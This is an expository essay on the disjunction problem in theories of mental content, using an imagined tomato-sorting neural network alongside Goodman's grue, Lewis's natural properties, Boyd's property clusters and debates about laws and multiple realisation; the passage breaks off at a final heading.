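# Natural Properties and Arbitrary Disjunctions in Attributing Content to Internal States

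## Internal states and the many properties they could represent

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a theory of content is an account of what makes an internal state of an animal or machine represent one thing rather than another. Researchers say that activity in part of a rat's brain represents the rat's location, or that a pattern of activation in a neural network represents cats. Such claims usually start from a correlation. The state tends to occur when the rat is in a particular place, or when a picture contains a cat. But a state that correlates with one property correlates with endlessly many others, most of them arbitrary combinations that nobody would propose as what the state represents. Many theories of content therefore restrict which properties a state can represent. Some require the property to be natural, which means roughly that the things that have it resemble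 one another in ways that matter to causes, laws and predictions. Others require a law that links the property to something the system produces.

### Content, vehicle and error

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) defines representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for something, often something outside the system. A representation's content is what it stands for, and its vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries that content, such as the firing of a neuron or a vector of activations. Researchers can study a vehicle closely without knowing what content it has, or whether it has any.

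The content of an internal state determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. A person who takes a white wall to be red misrepresents the wall, and a theory of content has to allow for such errors, which mere indication does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the spots that mean that Colleen has measles with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles". If the spots mean measles in the way that smoke means fire, then she has measles, whereas the sentence keeps its meaning even when she is well.

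Many machine learning researchers use the word "representation" more loosely. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a permissive usage on which a state represents whatever it carries information about. On this usage, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a patch of texture at once. This is harmless for many engineering purposes, but it provides no notion of error and no single answer to what a state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the stricter question of what makes a representation in an AI model stand for cats, and not for dogs or cat-shaped things.

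Contents of this kind are properties, and a property differs from the set of things that have it. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa. Having a heart and having a kidney are still different properties, even though the same creatures have both. On the dominant view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, distinct properties can have exactly the same instances, while distinct sets never have exactly the same members. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work gave "natural property" its current sense, instead identified a property with the set of its instances. But he counted merely possible things, such as talking donkeys, among the instances, so having a heart and having a kidney are different properties on his view too, because there could be a creature with only one of the organs. An observer who watches a machine at work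 collects only a set of actual cases, the items that turned a state on and the items that did not, and many properties fit the same set.

### The tomato sorter

Imagine a sorting machine over a cannery's conveyor belt. A camera feeds a small neural network, and one of the network's internal states, R, opens a gate that sends the item below to the canning line. During training, workers corrected the machine until it kept ripe tomatoes and let everything else pass. R now comes on for ripe tomatoes and, in poor light, sometimes for a red rubber ball. In good light, the camera picks up surface texture, and R stays off for the ball.

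Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* describes a similar case, in which a creature called Democritus has a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near and makes Democritus grab and eat it. Most orange round things in the area are peaches. The mechanism could represent peaches, orange round things, food, or whatever is good for digestive systems, and a simple theory that appeals to biological function supports all of these interpretations at once. R raises the same difficulty, as four candidates for its content show.

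Most people would answer *tomato* (short, from here on, for "ripe tomato"). That fits the machine's purpose and makes its response to the rubber ball a mistake. But the answer is suspiciously convenient, because the purpose belongs to the cannery. A theory of content should find something about the machine, its history or its surroundings that favours "tomato" over "fruit" or "thing fit for canning", which are also present whenever a ripe tomato is.

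*Red and round* is closer to what a camera can detect, and it explains why a ball can turn R on. If this is the content, R represents the ball accurately, and the fault lies in the arrangement that sends red round things to the cans. But in good light R stays off for red balls, which are still red and round. The proposal therefore has the awkward consequence that the sorter makes an error each time it rejects a red ball, even though the cannery counts the rejection as correct.

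*Tomato or red ball in poor light* matches R's actual causes most closely. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* gives the basic formula of causal theories of content, on which a state expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the state. Red balls in poor light do cause R, at least in some positions, so the formula includes them in R's content, and R is no longer in error when such a ball causes it. Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009) describes a thermometer whose glass may have a hole in it. Strictly, the height of the column guarantees only that there is no hole and the temperature is 10°C, or there is a small hole and it is 10.5°C, or a larger one and it is 11°C, and so on. A perfect fit for R would likewise have to mention the angle of the ball and the dust on the lens. The disjunction problem is the difficulty of excluding such additions.

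Nobody would propose that the network represents the property *tomato examined before 1 January 2030 or lemon examined on or after that date*, but every tomato the sorter has kept so far has that property. It is modeled on "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented predicate for things that are green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before it. The network's lack of a clock does not rule this candidate out, just as its lack of a test for tomato DNA does not rule out "tomato". The candidate "tomato or red ball in poor light" at least groups things that look alike on camera. Tomatoes examined before 2030 and lemons examined later share nothing that explains or predicts anything, so the property that combines them is an arbitrary disjunction.

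How an event is classified depends on which candidate property R represents. If R represents the property as present when it is on and as absent when it is off, each event is a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection, in the terms of signal detection. The table assumes that the machine itself does not change in 2030.

| Candidate content | Red ball in poor light, R on | Red ball in good light, R off | Tomato in 2030, R on | Lemon in 2030, R off |
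|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | False alarm | Correct rejection | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Red and round | Hit | Miss | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Tomato or red ball in poor light | Hit | Correct rejection | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Tomato before 2030 or lemon from 2030 | False alarm | Correct rejection | False alarm | Miss |

Martínez shows that, for Democritus, we can't find the right row by comparing how much good R does under each description. The mechanism's average benefit is the same whether we describe it as a detector of peaches or of orange round things, because changing the description only changes how we classify the same meals.

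The content attributed to R determines which of the sorter's responses count as errors and so need correcting. It also determines what to expect in new cases. A sorter that works properly will keep a ripe yellow tomato if R represents tomatoes, but not if R represents red and round things.

### Counting the properties that fit

A small example shows how many properties can fit the record of when R came on. Suppose that the sorter could meet only 20 situations, and that engineers have tried it in 12 of them, with tomatoes, lemons and green peppers, all in good light and before 2030. R came on for every tomato and for nothing else. If we treat a property as a way of dividing the situations into those where it is present and those where it is absent, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible properties. The record fixes the answer in 12 situations and leaves two options open in each of the other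 eight, so 2^8 = 256 properties fit the whole record. Any two of them differ in at least one untried situation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general formula, *k*^(*n*−*m*), for the number of functions that fit *m* observations when there are *n* cases and *k* possible answers per case.

All four candidates for R are among the 256, provided the untried situations include a red ball in each kind of light and a tomato and a lemon in 2030. Most of the other 252 have no name in any language, but they still matter because, in any single untried situation, the property is present under 128 of the 256 divisions and absent under the other 128. So someone who began by treating every division as equally likely would be as unsure about the thirteenth situation as about the first. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* likewise points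 out that a Bayesian prior that spreads belief evenly over all functions leads, after the data, to belief spread evenly over all functions that fit.

If anything, 256 is too low, because it counts divisions, and on the dominant view several properties can share one division. A content that leaves room for error also need not match the record perfectly. If up to one mismatch is allowed in the twelve trials, the number of divisions rises to 13 × 256, or 3,328. Further trials would help only if the list of situations were short and closed. With 100 possible situations and the same 12 trials, about 3 × 10^26 divisions match the record perfectly.

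In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) note that if a network has N possible internal states, there are 2^N possible properties of those states. Ten on-off units give 1,024 states and about 1.8 × 10^308 properties. Most of these properties, they argue, are arbitrary divisions of the activation space, and they reserve the word "representation" for structures that track some regularity and play a reproducible part in the network's computation. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) warn, based on recent work on large models, that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows with the size of the model. A correlation found by searching through a large network is therefore weak evidence about content, even when the correlation is strong.

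This shows that agreement with the record cannot determine R's content, and that a theory must restrict which properties are eligible. It does not prove that R has no definite content.

### The two forms of the requirement

One restriction, the naturalness requirement, concerns the property by itself. A represented property must be natural, or at least natural enough, since naturalness comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Human influence is irrelevant to naturalness in this sense, so "arbitrary" is a better opposite of "natural" than "artificial" is. Applied to the sorter, the requirement rules out the property with the date in it. It also counts against "tomato or red ball in poor light", but less decisively, because the two kinds of object look alike.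 It does not clearly decide between "tomato" and "red and round".

The nomic requirement is that a represented property figure in a law linking it to an output property, that is, a property of what the system produces in response. Zalabardo (1995), in *A Problem for Information Theoretic Semantics*, sets out a version for judgments, on which a judgment expresses the property P if the judgment has some suitable property Q and it is a law that P's cause Q's under certain conditions. The definition needs Q because laws connect particular events only through the properties those events have. For example, a law can mention R's coming on, but not R's coming on at 10:14 last Tuesday.

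A law also differs from a correlation that happens to hold. Suppose every tomato in the engineers' trials came from one farm, and everything else came from elsewhere. Whether R comes on then correlates perfectly with whether the item came from that farm. But a tomato from another farm would also have turned R on, so the farm is not part of any law about R. The date isn't either, if a tomato that turned R on this year would also have done so in 2030. The twelve trials alone cannot establish these claims about what would have happened.

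"Output property" can be read in two ways. On the occurrence reading, which Zalabardo and Boghossian use, the output is the occurrence of the internal state, and the relevant law runs from things on the belt to R. This reading favours properties that the camera can respond to, such as colour, shape and texture. Being a tomato also qualifies, because tomatoes cause R through their appearance, but so does being a red ball in poor light. Zalabardo similarly notes that when a person mistakes a cow for a horse, being a horsy-looking cow is also lawfully sufficient to produce the judgment "horse". The occurrence reading therefore needs a further principle to select the right law.

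On the results reading, the output is the behaviour the state leads to and the results of that behaviour. The gate opens, the item goes to the canning line, and the cannery gets good canned tomatoes or a spoiled batch. This reading excludes the ball from the state's content, because being a tomato helps to explain, in a lawful way, why opening the gate ends well, and being a rubber ball does not. Baker and colleagues use a similar step for an area of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responds in just the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. The information it carries then concerns "faces or face-like objects". If we take its task to be recognising other people, however, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation.

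The results reading also has a problem, because canning succeeds only if the tomato is free of rot and poison, and a law about successful canning would mention those conditions too. Martínez finds the same problem in the case of Democritus, where the property that best explains the benefit is being a nutritious, unpoisoned peach with no predator nearby. The occurrence reading moves the content of R towards what the camera can detect, while the results reading moves it towards everything that makes an item worth keeping, and "tomato" lies somewhere between the two.

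## What makes a property natural

A theory that restricts content to natural properties needs a way to tell them from arbitrary ones. Goodman's discussion of "grue" shows why the obvious test, the wording of the definition, fails. That test would count "tomato examined before 1 January 2030 or lemon examined on or after that date" as arbitrary because it contains an "or" and a date, and "tomato" as natural because it contains neither. Most later accounts of naturalness try to replace this test with something better.

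### Grue and bleen

A thing is grue if it is green and observed before some future time *t*, or blue and not observed before *t*. It doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald observed so far has been green and, since *t* is still to come, also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that emeralds not observed before *t* are green, while the second implies that they are blue.

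We take the examined emeralds to confirm that all emeralds are green, but not that all emeralds are grue. In Goodman's terms, "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. Both inferences have the form "all observed emeralds have been F, so all emeralds are F", so their form cannot explain why only one is good. Goodman called the task of explaining this the new riddle of induction.

It is tempting to reply that "grue" is disjunctive and mentions a time. Goodman's response uses a second invented word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. The two vocabularies divide the same things differently:

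| Thing | In our words | In the other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Emerald observed before *t* | Green | Grue |
| Sapphire observed before *t* | Blue | Bleen |
| Emerald not observed before *t* | Green | Bleen |
| Sapphire not observed before *t* | Blue | Grue |

A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*". For this speaker, "green" is the disjunctive word that mentions a time, so they can raise any objection to its form that we raise to the form of "grue". *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011) concludes that the words people start from seem to determine which generalisations their experiences support, even when those generalisations contradict each other.

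The same argument applies to the sorter. Let a "tomon" be a tomato examined before 2030 or a lemon examined later, and a "lemato" a lemon examined before 2030 or a tomato examined later. A tomato is then a tomon examined before 2030 or a lemato examined later. Since being a tomato can also be defined with an "or", the "or" in the definition of "tomon" does not disqualify being a tomon as a natural property.

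The symmetry between "green" and "grue" is less complete than it looks. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, points out that judgments about which hypotheses to project nearly always depend on background theories, and ours do not treat the two words alike. Traces of metals such as chromium make emeralds green, and chromium absorbs the same light whether or not anyone has looked at the stone. Goodman's speaker would have to rewrite the physics of light as well as the colour words. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, observes that the riddle is new only because of its argument that no account of induction could ever favour the ordinary continuation. That argument needs a perfect symmetry, and Norton uses this dependence to argue against it. Still, the facts about chromium help only if something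 other than the words favours describing them in ordinary terms rather than grue-like ones.

### Entrenchment and innate similarity

Goodman's own answer appeals to the history of language. People have often used "green" to project from observed cases to unobserved ones, and have hardly ever used "grue" that way. "Green" is therefore better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman preferred the one with the better entrenched predicate. In his view, categories are right because they are entrenched, rather than the reverse.

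*Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022), the online version of a much older article, argues that entrenchment does not solve Goodman's riddle of induction. Even if it did, it would be of little use to a theory of content. All past uses of the word "green" were made before *t*, so they fit the meaning "grue" as well as "green". To say that people have been projecting green, we must already know what their word means, and that is the kind of fact a theory of content is supposed to explain. It would also be odd if the content of a state in a rat's brain depended on the history of human vocabulary.

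The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" that humans and other animals are born with a tendency, older than language, to treat some things as more alike than others. Without it they could not learn from experience, because a new case always resembles the old ones in some respects and differs in others. Natural selection explains why these inborn standards work fairly well, since animals that generalised badly tended to leave fewer descendants. Scientists then improve on the standards. Colour, for example, stands out in human perception but matters little in physics. Boyd describes Quine's method as second-order induction, in which people learn from the record of their past inductions which categories to trust.

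Quine's proposal has the advantage of applying to animals without words. But selection before *t* could not have favoured animals that group things by green over those that group them by grue, because the two would have behaved alike. The evolutionary explanation works only if green, and not grue, is the sort of property that pigments and eyes respond to, which would be a fact about the properties themselves.

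### Lewis's abundant and sparse properties

David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, starts from an abundant conception of properties, on which any class of actual or possible things is a property, however miscellaneous. English, or the brain's patterns of neural firing, could specify only a tiny minority of these. Any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so we cannot tell how alike they are by counting the ones they share. Nor can we tell this way whether a thing has changed, because on the abundant conception alone everything changes all the time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* points out.

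Lewis singles out a small minority of properties as natural, and uses them to describe resemblance and causal powers. He took the idea from David Armstrong's theory of universals, which are entities wholly present in each thing that has them. Armstrong holds that there are only as many universals as it takes to account for the resemblances and causal powers of things. There may be a universal for unit charge, but there is none for being golden, wooden or grue. In the simplest version of Lewis's account, a property is perfectly natural if the things that have it are exactly those that share a single universal. Lewis did not insist on universals, and allowed that a philosopher could instead treat naturalness as an undefined basic notion or define it in terms of resemblance among things.

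On this view, the speaker of the grue language has a coherent vocabulary but the wrong basic predicates. Lewis points out that for any theory, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The theory can then be stated as the single axiom "everything is F". If we could choose basic predicates freely, all theories would be equally simple, and simplicity would be useless as a guide to the laws of nature. Lewis therefore requires basic predicates to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

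Lewis also insisted that people do not make a property natural by taking an interest in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics regard the distinction between natural and unnatural properties as a projection of human concerns onto the world.

### Measuring naturalness by definitions

Few of the properties people talk about are perfectly natural. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis gave mass, charge and the "colour" of quarks as likely examples, and left it to physicists to complete the list. He ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, with utterly miscellaneous classes far below. A class ranks lower if connecting it to the perfectly natural properties takes a longer chain of definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this as the rule that F is more natural than G if some definition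 of F in perfectly natural terms is simpler than every such definition of G.

A comparison from the encyclopedia's entry on natural properties shows how the rule works. Suppose adjacency and charge are perfectly natural, where A*xy* means "*x* is adjacent to *y*" and C*x* means "*x* is charged".

- Being adjacent to something charged: ∃*y* (A*xy* ∧ C*y*)
- Being adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged: ∃*y* (A*xy* ∧ ¬C*y* ∧ ∃*z* (A*yz* ∧ C*z*))

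If we count predicates and logical symbols but not variables or brackets, the first definition has 4 symbols and the second has 10, so the first property is more natural.

We can do the same for grue if we pretend that green, blue and being observed before *t* are perfectly natural. "Green" then takes one symbol, and "grue" takes eight, as (Green ∧ Observed) ∨ (Blue ∧ ¬Observed). If we start from grue and bleen instead of green and blue, "grue" takes one symbol and "green" takes eight. The count favours green only because of the list we started from, so Lewis's answer to the riddle works only if one list is objectively correct.

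The length of a definition also depends on the logical vocabulary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* acknowledges. With a single connective for "if, then, otherwise", "grue" can be defined as "if observed, then green; otherwise blue" in four symbols instead of eight.

The serious difficulty is that green and blue are far from the start of the chain. A definition of "green" in terms of mass, charge and distance would have to cover every arrangement of particles that reflects light in the right way. A definition of "tomato" would have to cover cells, genes and perhaps ancestry. The philosopher Theodore Sider objected in 1995 that many such properties may have only infinite definitions, which would make green and grue equally natural. He was more optimistic about finite definitions in a 2011 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an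 entirely open question whether the rule succeeds.

Finite definitions would not remove the problem. Suppose that "tomato", "lemon" and "examined before 2030" each take a trillion symbols to define. The dated property then takes about four trillion, because its definition includes the examination clause twice, so it correctly counts as less natural than "tomato". But "electron or perfect sphere" might take only a few dozen symbols, which would make it far more natural than either by this measure. Learning that something is a tomato tells us about its taste, its seeds and how long it will keep, while learning that it is an electron or a perfect sphere tells us almost nothing else about it.

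### Properties that a mechanism keeps together

Boyd starts from everyday predictions like these. On his account, many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. The word "homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes how a body keeps its temperature steady. Boyd's main example is biological species. The members of a species share features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, though imperfectly, and in sexually reproducing species, interbreeding helps to keep those features together.

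Tomatoes fit this description well. The plant's genes and the way the fruit develops produce its flesh, seeds, acidity and smell together, so a few of these features are good evidence for the rest. A yellow tomato lacks one of the usual features but is still a tomato. Boyd does not expect a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, and he accepts that some cases will be indeterminate. When one species is splitting into two, there are populations in between, and a definition that assigned each of them to one species or the other would misrepresent how evolution works.

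Ian Hacking had objected that when a kind rests on family resemblance, people rather than nature group its members. Boyd replied that a causal process unites the properties in a species, whatever people decide. In his example, the definition of "gene" has to follow the causal facts because biologists use the category to explain and predict, whereas the definition of "fish fork" can be largely a matter of convention.

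This account rules out the dated property without counting symbols, because no mechanism links tomatoes examined before 2030 with lemons examined afterwards. It also separates "tomato" from "red and round", which definition length does not usefully do. "Red and round" probably has the shorter physical definition, because it leaves out the biology, but red round things have little in common beyond their look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers deny for a similar reason that white things form a natural kind, and it recommends distinguishing natural kinds from natural properties. Which of the sorter's two most plausible contents is more natural may therefore depend on whether we apply the notion of a natural kind or that of a natural property.

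A cluster is useful only for some purposes, which suggests that naturalness may be relative to a science. Botanists class the tomato as a berry, along with the grape. A food technologist cares more about acidity, which affects how much heating the cans need, and might group tomatoes with other acidic foods. "Thing fit for canning" is a reasonable category in food technology, though a poor one in botany. Naturalness is still not a matter of taste, because although we have to settle on a science first, the facts then determine which categories support its generalisations.

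Jonathan Schaffer avoids that choice by treating all the sciences as equally good guides to the perfectly natural properties. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, remark that this fits badly with Lewis's idea that the perfectly natural properties are independent of one another. For example, the biological facts about a tomato are not independent of the chemical ones.

### Whether one ranking can do every job

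Dorr and Hawthorne ask more broadly whether any single ranking of properties could do everything Lewis wanted from naturalness. They list eleven principles, including that more natural properties are supposed to have simpler definitions, make the things that share them more similar, and be easier to refer to. The perfectly natural ones should provide a complete description of the world and allow a simple statement of its laws. People can debate each of these fairly clear claims separately, and Dorr and Hawthorne prefer such debates to arguments over whether one "accepts" natural properties.

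The principles seem to conflict over disjunctions, which is a particular problem for theories of content. Even if F and G are perfectly natural properties, something that is F and something that is G may be extremely unlike each other, so judged by similarity, being F-or-G can be about as unnatural as a property gets. But its definition is only slightly longer than that of F, and anyone who can refer to F and to G can easily refer to F-or-G. Judged by simplicity, a disjunction of seventeen perfectly natural properties should be much less natural than a disjunction of two, but judged by similarity, the two disjunctions may be equally unnatural.

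Exact masses cause a different conflict. Suppose that perfect duplicates never differ in mass, and that the smallest parts of things could have any mass. On Lewis's account of duplicates, any two such parts with different masses must then differ in some perfectly natural property, and the obvious candidates are exact masses, such as having a mass of 3 grams. But a thing of 3 grams can be almost exactly like a thing of 3.0001 grams, so the distinction between them marks little difference in character. Laws that mentioned only exact masses would also be enormous lists of cases.

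Dorr and Hawthorne set out these doubts without endorsing them. The conflict over disjunction may disappear, for instance, if similarity depends on the total naturalness of the properties that two things share and of the properties that only one of them has. They also discuss Brian Weatherson's argument that green is highly projectible although it is far from fundamental. They think Weatherson too quickly equates the role of naturalness in inductive reasoning with projectibility. Even so, the example shows that calling a property "natural" in the sense of "fundamental" may be very different from calling it "natural" in the sense of "good for predictions".

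A theory of content can allow several rankings of naturalness if it specifies which one it uses. Perfect naturalness is too strict a requirement. Neither "tomato" nor "red and round" is perfectly natural, so requiring it would leave the sorter's state R without content, along with nearly every state of every animal. Definition length is useful when one candidate contains another, as the dated property contains "tomato", but it gives poor results for unrelated candidates. The predictive notion is the most usable. On this notion, a property is natural enough to be represented if the things that have it are alike, for some causal reason, in further ways that matter to the explanations at hand.

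The dated property fails the test of predictive naturalness in any science. "Tomato" does well in botany. "Red and round" does badly there but well in optics, because red round things affect a camera in similar ways. A theory of content that relies on this test therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of explanations over another, and the reason cannot be that those explanations give the content we expected.

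## Disjunctive properties in laws and causal explanations

If arbitrary disjunctions never occurred in laws, a theory of content could exclude them by requiring that a law connect the represented property to an output property. It would not need a separate ranking of properties by naturalness, or a reason to prefer botanical properties to optical ones. Whether this works depends on what a law of nature is.

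### Laws as relations between properties

Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, argues against the simplest view of laws, that a law is a true generalisation that all F's, everywhere and at all times, are G. Suppose it is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419, and that miners find diamonds only in a rock called kimberlite and find nothing else there. Then everything that comes out of kimberlite has that refractive index, but this is not a law unless some further law ties diamonds to kimberlite. If we replace a property in a law with another property that exactly the same things have, the generalisation stays true but may no longer be a law.

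Dretske's explanation is that a law concerns properties rather than the things that have them. It has the form "F-ness → G-ness", where the arrow means roughly "yields". David Armstrong similarly held that a law is a relation of "nomic necessitation", N(F, G), between two universals. *The Nature of Laws* (Tooley 1977) defends another version of this view. The relation is contingent, so the world could have had different laws. But where it holds, any F must be G, and anything that became an F would be G too. A mere generalisation does not extend to hypothetical cases. Even if every dog born at sea, past and future, is a cocker spaniel, it doesn't follow that dachshunds would have cocker spaniel pups if someone bred them on a ship.

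This suits a theory of content, which must also distinguish between properties that the same things have, as with the tomatoes that all came from one farm.

The view's weak point is its inference from a relation between properties to what individual things do. Dretske admits he has no proof that the inference is valid, and offers an analogy with public office. The US president must consult Congress on certain matters, whoever the president is, because the law relates the two offices. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals", Lewis objects to answers of this kind on the grounds that calling a relation "necessitation" does not explain how it could necessitate anything.

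### Laws as the best summary

Lewis did without the extra relation. Loewer's *Humean Supervenience* quotes his description of the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". On this picture, everything else, including the laws, depends on how natural properties are arranged across space and time. The laws are the generalisations in whichever true theory of the whole arrangement best balances simplicity and informativeness. This excludes a complete list of events, which is informative but far too long, and "everything is identical to itself", which is short but uninformative.

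Lewis had to restrict the vocabulary to predicates for perfectly natural properties to give "best" a definite meaning, since an invented predicate could make any theory simple. Because his account of laws relies on naturalness, he could not then explain naturalness in terms of laws. Armstrong's account of laws also relies on a prior account of properties. Only universals enter into N(F, G), and Armstrong excluded disjunctive universals for separate reasons. On both accounts, the claim that disjunctions occur in no laws follows from an earlier decision about properties, so the nomic requirement is less independent of the naturalness requirement than it seems.

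The two accounts differ over laws that never operate. Tooley imagines a world with ten types of fundamental particle, which allow 55 pairings: 45 of different types and ten of the same type. Physicists have found a separate, unrelated law for 54 of them, but particles of types X and Y never meet. Tooley thinks it reasonable to believe that a 55th law exists, although nothing the particles ever do could determine which law it is. A follower of Lewis can deny that there is such a law. This disagreement hardly matters for the sorter, since anything we would say about its response to an unfamiliar fruit follows from laws about light and circuits that operate constantly.

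### Whether a disjunction can occur in a law

Suppose the engineers discover that a voltage spike in the camera's cable also turns R on. Since tomatoes and spikes each lawfully cause R to come on, R comes on whenever there is a tomato or a spike. This holds for possible cases as well as actual ones, because if there were a tomato or a spike right now, R would come on. "Tomato or voltage spike" therefore passes the test that "from the one farm" failed, even though it is a highly arbitrary property.

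The dated property "tomato before 2030 or lemon from 2030" is easier to exclude because lemons don't turn R on in 2030, so no law links the whole disjunction to R. Requiring such a law still admits "tomato or voltage spike". If F's lawfully cause H and G's lawfully cause H, then every F-or-G causes H, and this generalisation supports claims about what would happen if something were F or G.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, denies that combining two laws in this way always produces a third. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat. Fodor does not think it is also a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. The combined statement is true, but Fodor holds that laws connect only natural kinds, and that this disjunction isn't one. However, Fodor also says that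 a natural kind is roughly what the laws of a science mention. Fodor acknowledges that this is circular and sees no way to avoid it.

We also can't ban the word "or" from laws. Tooley points out that in a partly random world there might be a law that anything with property P will have either Q or R, but no law that determines which. He designed his theory to allow such a law without assuming a property of being Q-or-R. Laws raise a parallel problem about "and". If all salt dissolves in water, then all salt that is in water and near a piece of gold dissolves, and this too is necessary. Tooley excludes such cases from the laws proper because they contain an irrelevant condition. A nomic requirement on content needs the same exclusion, or "tomato near a piece of gold" would be a candidate for what an internal state represents.

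### Jade and confirmation

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) looks for a reason to exclude disjunctions that does not already assume they are unfit for laws. His example is jade, which is really two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. For simplicity, we can ignore jade's other colours and use the generalisation that jade is green. If it is a law that jadeite is green and a law that nephrite is green, then anything that were jade would be green.

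Suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but later learn that every piece was jadeite. We have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. Each piece is still a positive instance of "jade is green", because it is both jade and green. According to Kim, each positive instance of a genuine law should make us more confident about the next case, whichever it is. This is projectibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* credits Goodman with the idea that it is connected with being a law.

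The jadeite supports the generalisation that all jade is green by removing one way in which it could have been false, but this isn't enough, because it needn't make us any more confident that nephrite is green. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that we start out 60% confident that all jadeite is green and 60% confident that all nephrite is, and treat the two questions as independent. Our confidence that all jade is green is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Once we are sure about jadeite, it rises to 60%, but our confidence about nephrite stays at 60%.

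Dretske makes the same point with ten tosses of a fair coin. After nine heads, the probability that all ten tosses land heads has risen from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, but we are no better at predicting the tenth toss. Dretske concludes that confirming a hypothesis means raising the probability that the unexamined cases resemble the examined ones.

If disjunctions were projectible in general, confirmation would be far too easy. Every tomato that turns R on is also an instance of "tomatoes and submarines turn R on". If enough tomatoes could confirm that generalisation, they would also confirm its consequence that submarines turn R on.

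A kind can be described with "or" and still support predictions. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but green emeralds from Africa support the claim that emeralds from elsewhere are green. Kim's explanation is that emeralds from different places are similar in a way that justifies the prediction, while jadeite and nephrite are not similar in this way.

Confirmation also depends on what people know, which makes it an awkward guide to laws, since laws, as Dretske says, hold whether or not anyone has discovered them. Before anyone had distinguished the two minerals, it was reasonable to generalise from jadeite to nephrite. Failure of confirmation is better treated as a symptom of the fact that nephrite lacks what makes jadeite behave as it does.

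### Money and pain

Kim's argument threatens many respectable properties, because their instances vary physically even more than jade's do. Fodor's example is money. According to Gresham's law, when two kinds of money have the same face value but one is worth more in itself, people hoard the more valuable kind. People pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques, so a physical description of all payments would be "wildly disjunctive". Philosophers call such a property multiply realised, meaning that different physical conditions amount to having it in different cases. Fodor argues that economists can still make good generalisations about money, because what payments have in common for an economist has little to do with what they are made of.

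Kim asks why we should think multiply realised properties are any fitter for laws than jade is. Suppose that one type of neural state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. It is then a law that a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the three states. If the disjunction of the three is unfit for laws, it is hard to see how pain could be fit for them. Kim argues that if we had confirmed only in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, we should not expect the same to hold for Martians, whose brains are wired differently. So Kim suspects that there is no single science of pain, only separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians.

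In *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Loewer (2009) reports Fodor's answer that confirmation depends on the predicates we use, not just on which things they apply to. "Pain" could then be projectible even though the long disjunction is not. Kim had already complained that this sort of answer locates a problem without solving it. The complaint is fair, since we would still want to know what makes one predicate better than the other.

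In the money case, people prefer to keep the more valuable of two things and spend the other, whatever the things are made of. That preference explains hoarding in every case, so what happened with silver in one country is evidence about what will happen with gold in another. Loewer also repeats Philip Kitcher's example of London, where more boys than girls were born for 82 years in a row. A biologist could trace the physical causes of every conception and add up the totals, but the unbroken run would still look like a huge coincidence. R. A. Fisher's explanation in terms of natural selection covers all the years together.

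Kim's Martians are unlike jade if a common cause makes them and humans respond to pain in similar ways. For example, if natural selection tends to make any animal anxious when it is hurt at unpredictable times, then evidence about humans is also evidence about Martians, though weaker than evidence from Martians themselves. If there is no such common cause, Kim is right that evidence about one doesn't support conclusions about the other. Multiple realisation by itself therefore doesn't make a property arbitrary, but we still need a reason to expect the different realisers to behave alike.

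We can use this point without accepting all of Fodor's view. Loewer finds it implausible that the laws of economics are basic facts over and above physics, because the laws of physics already determine how every coin moves. Loewer also describes a more modest view, on which economists pick out patterns that physical laws generate. Either view lets a theory of content appeal to generalisations about tomatoes, money or predators.

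### Disjuncts with something in common

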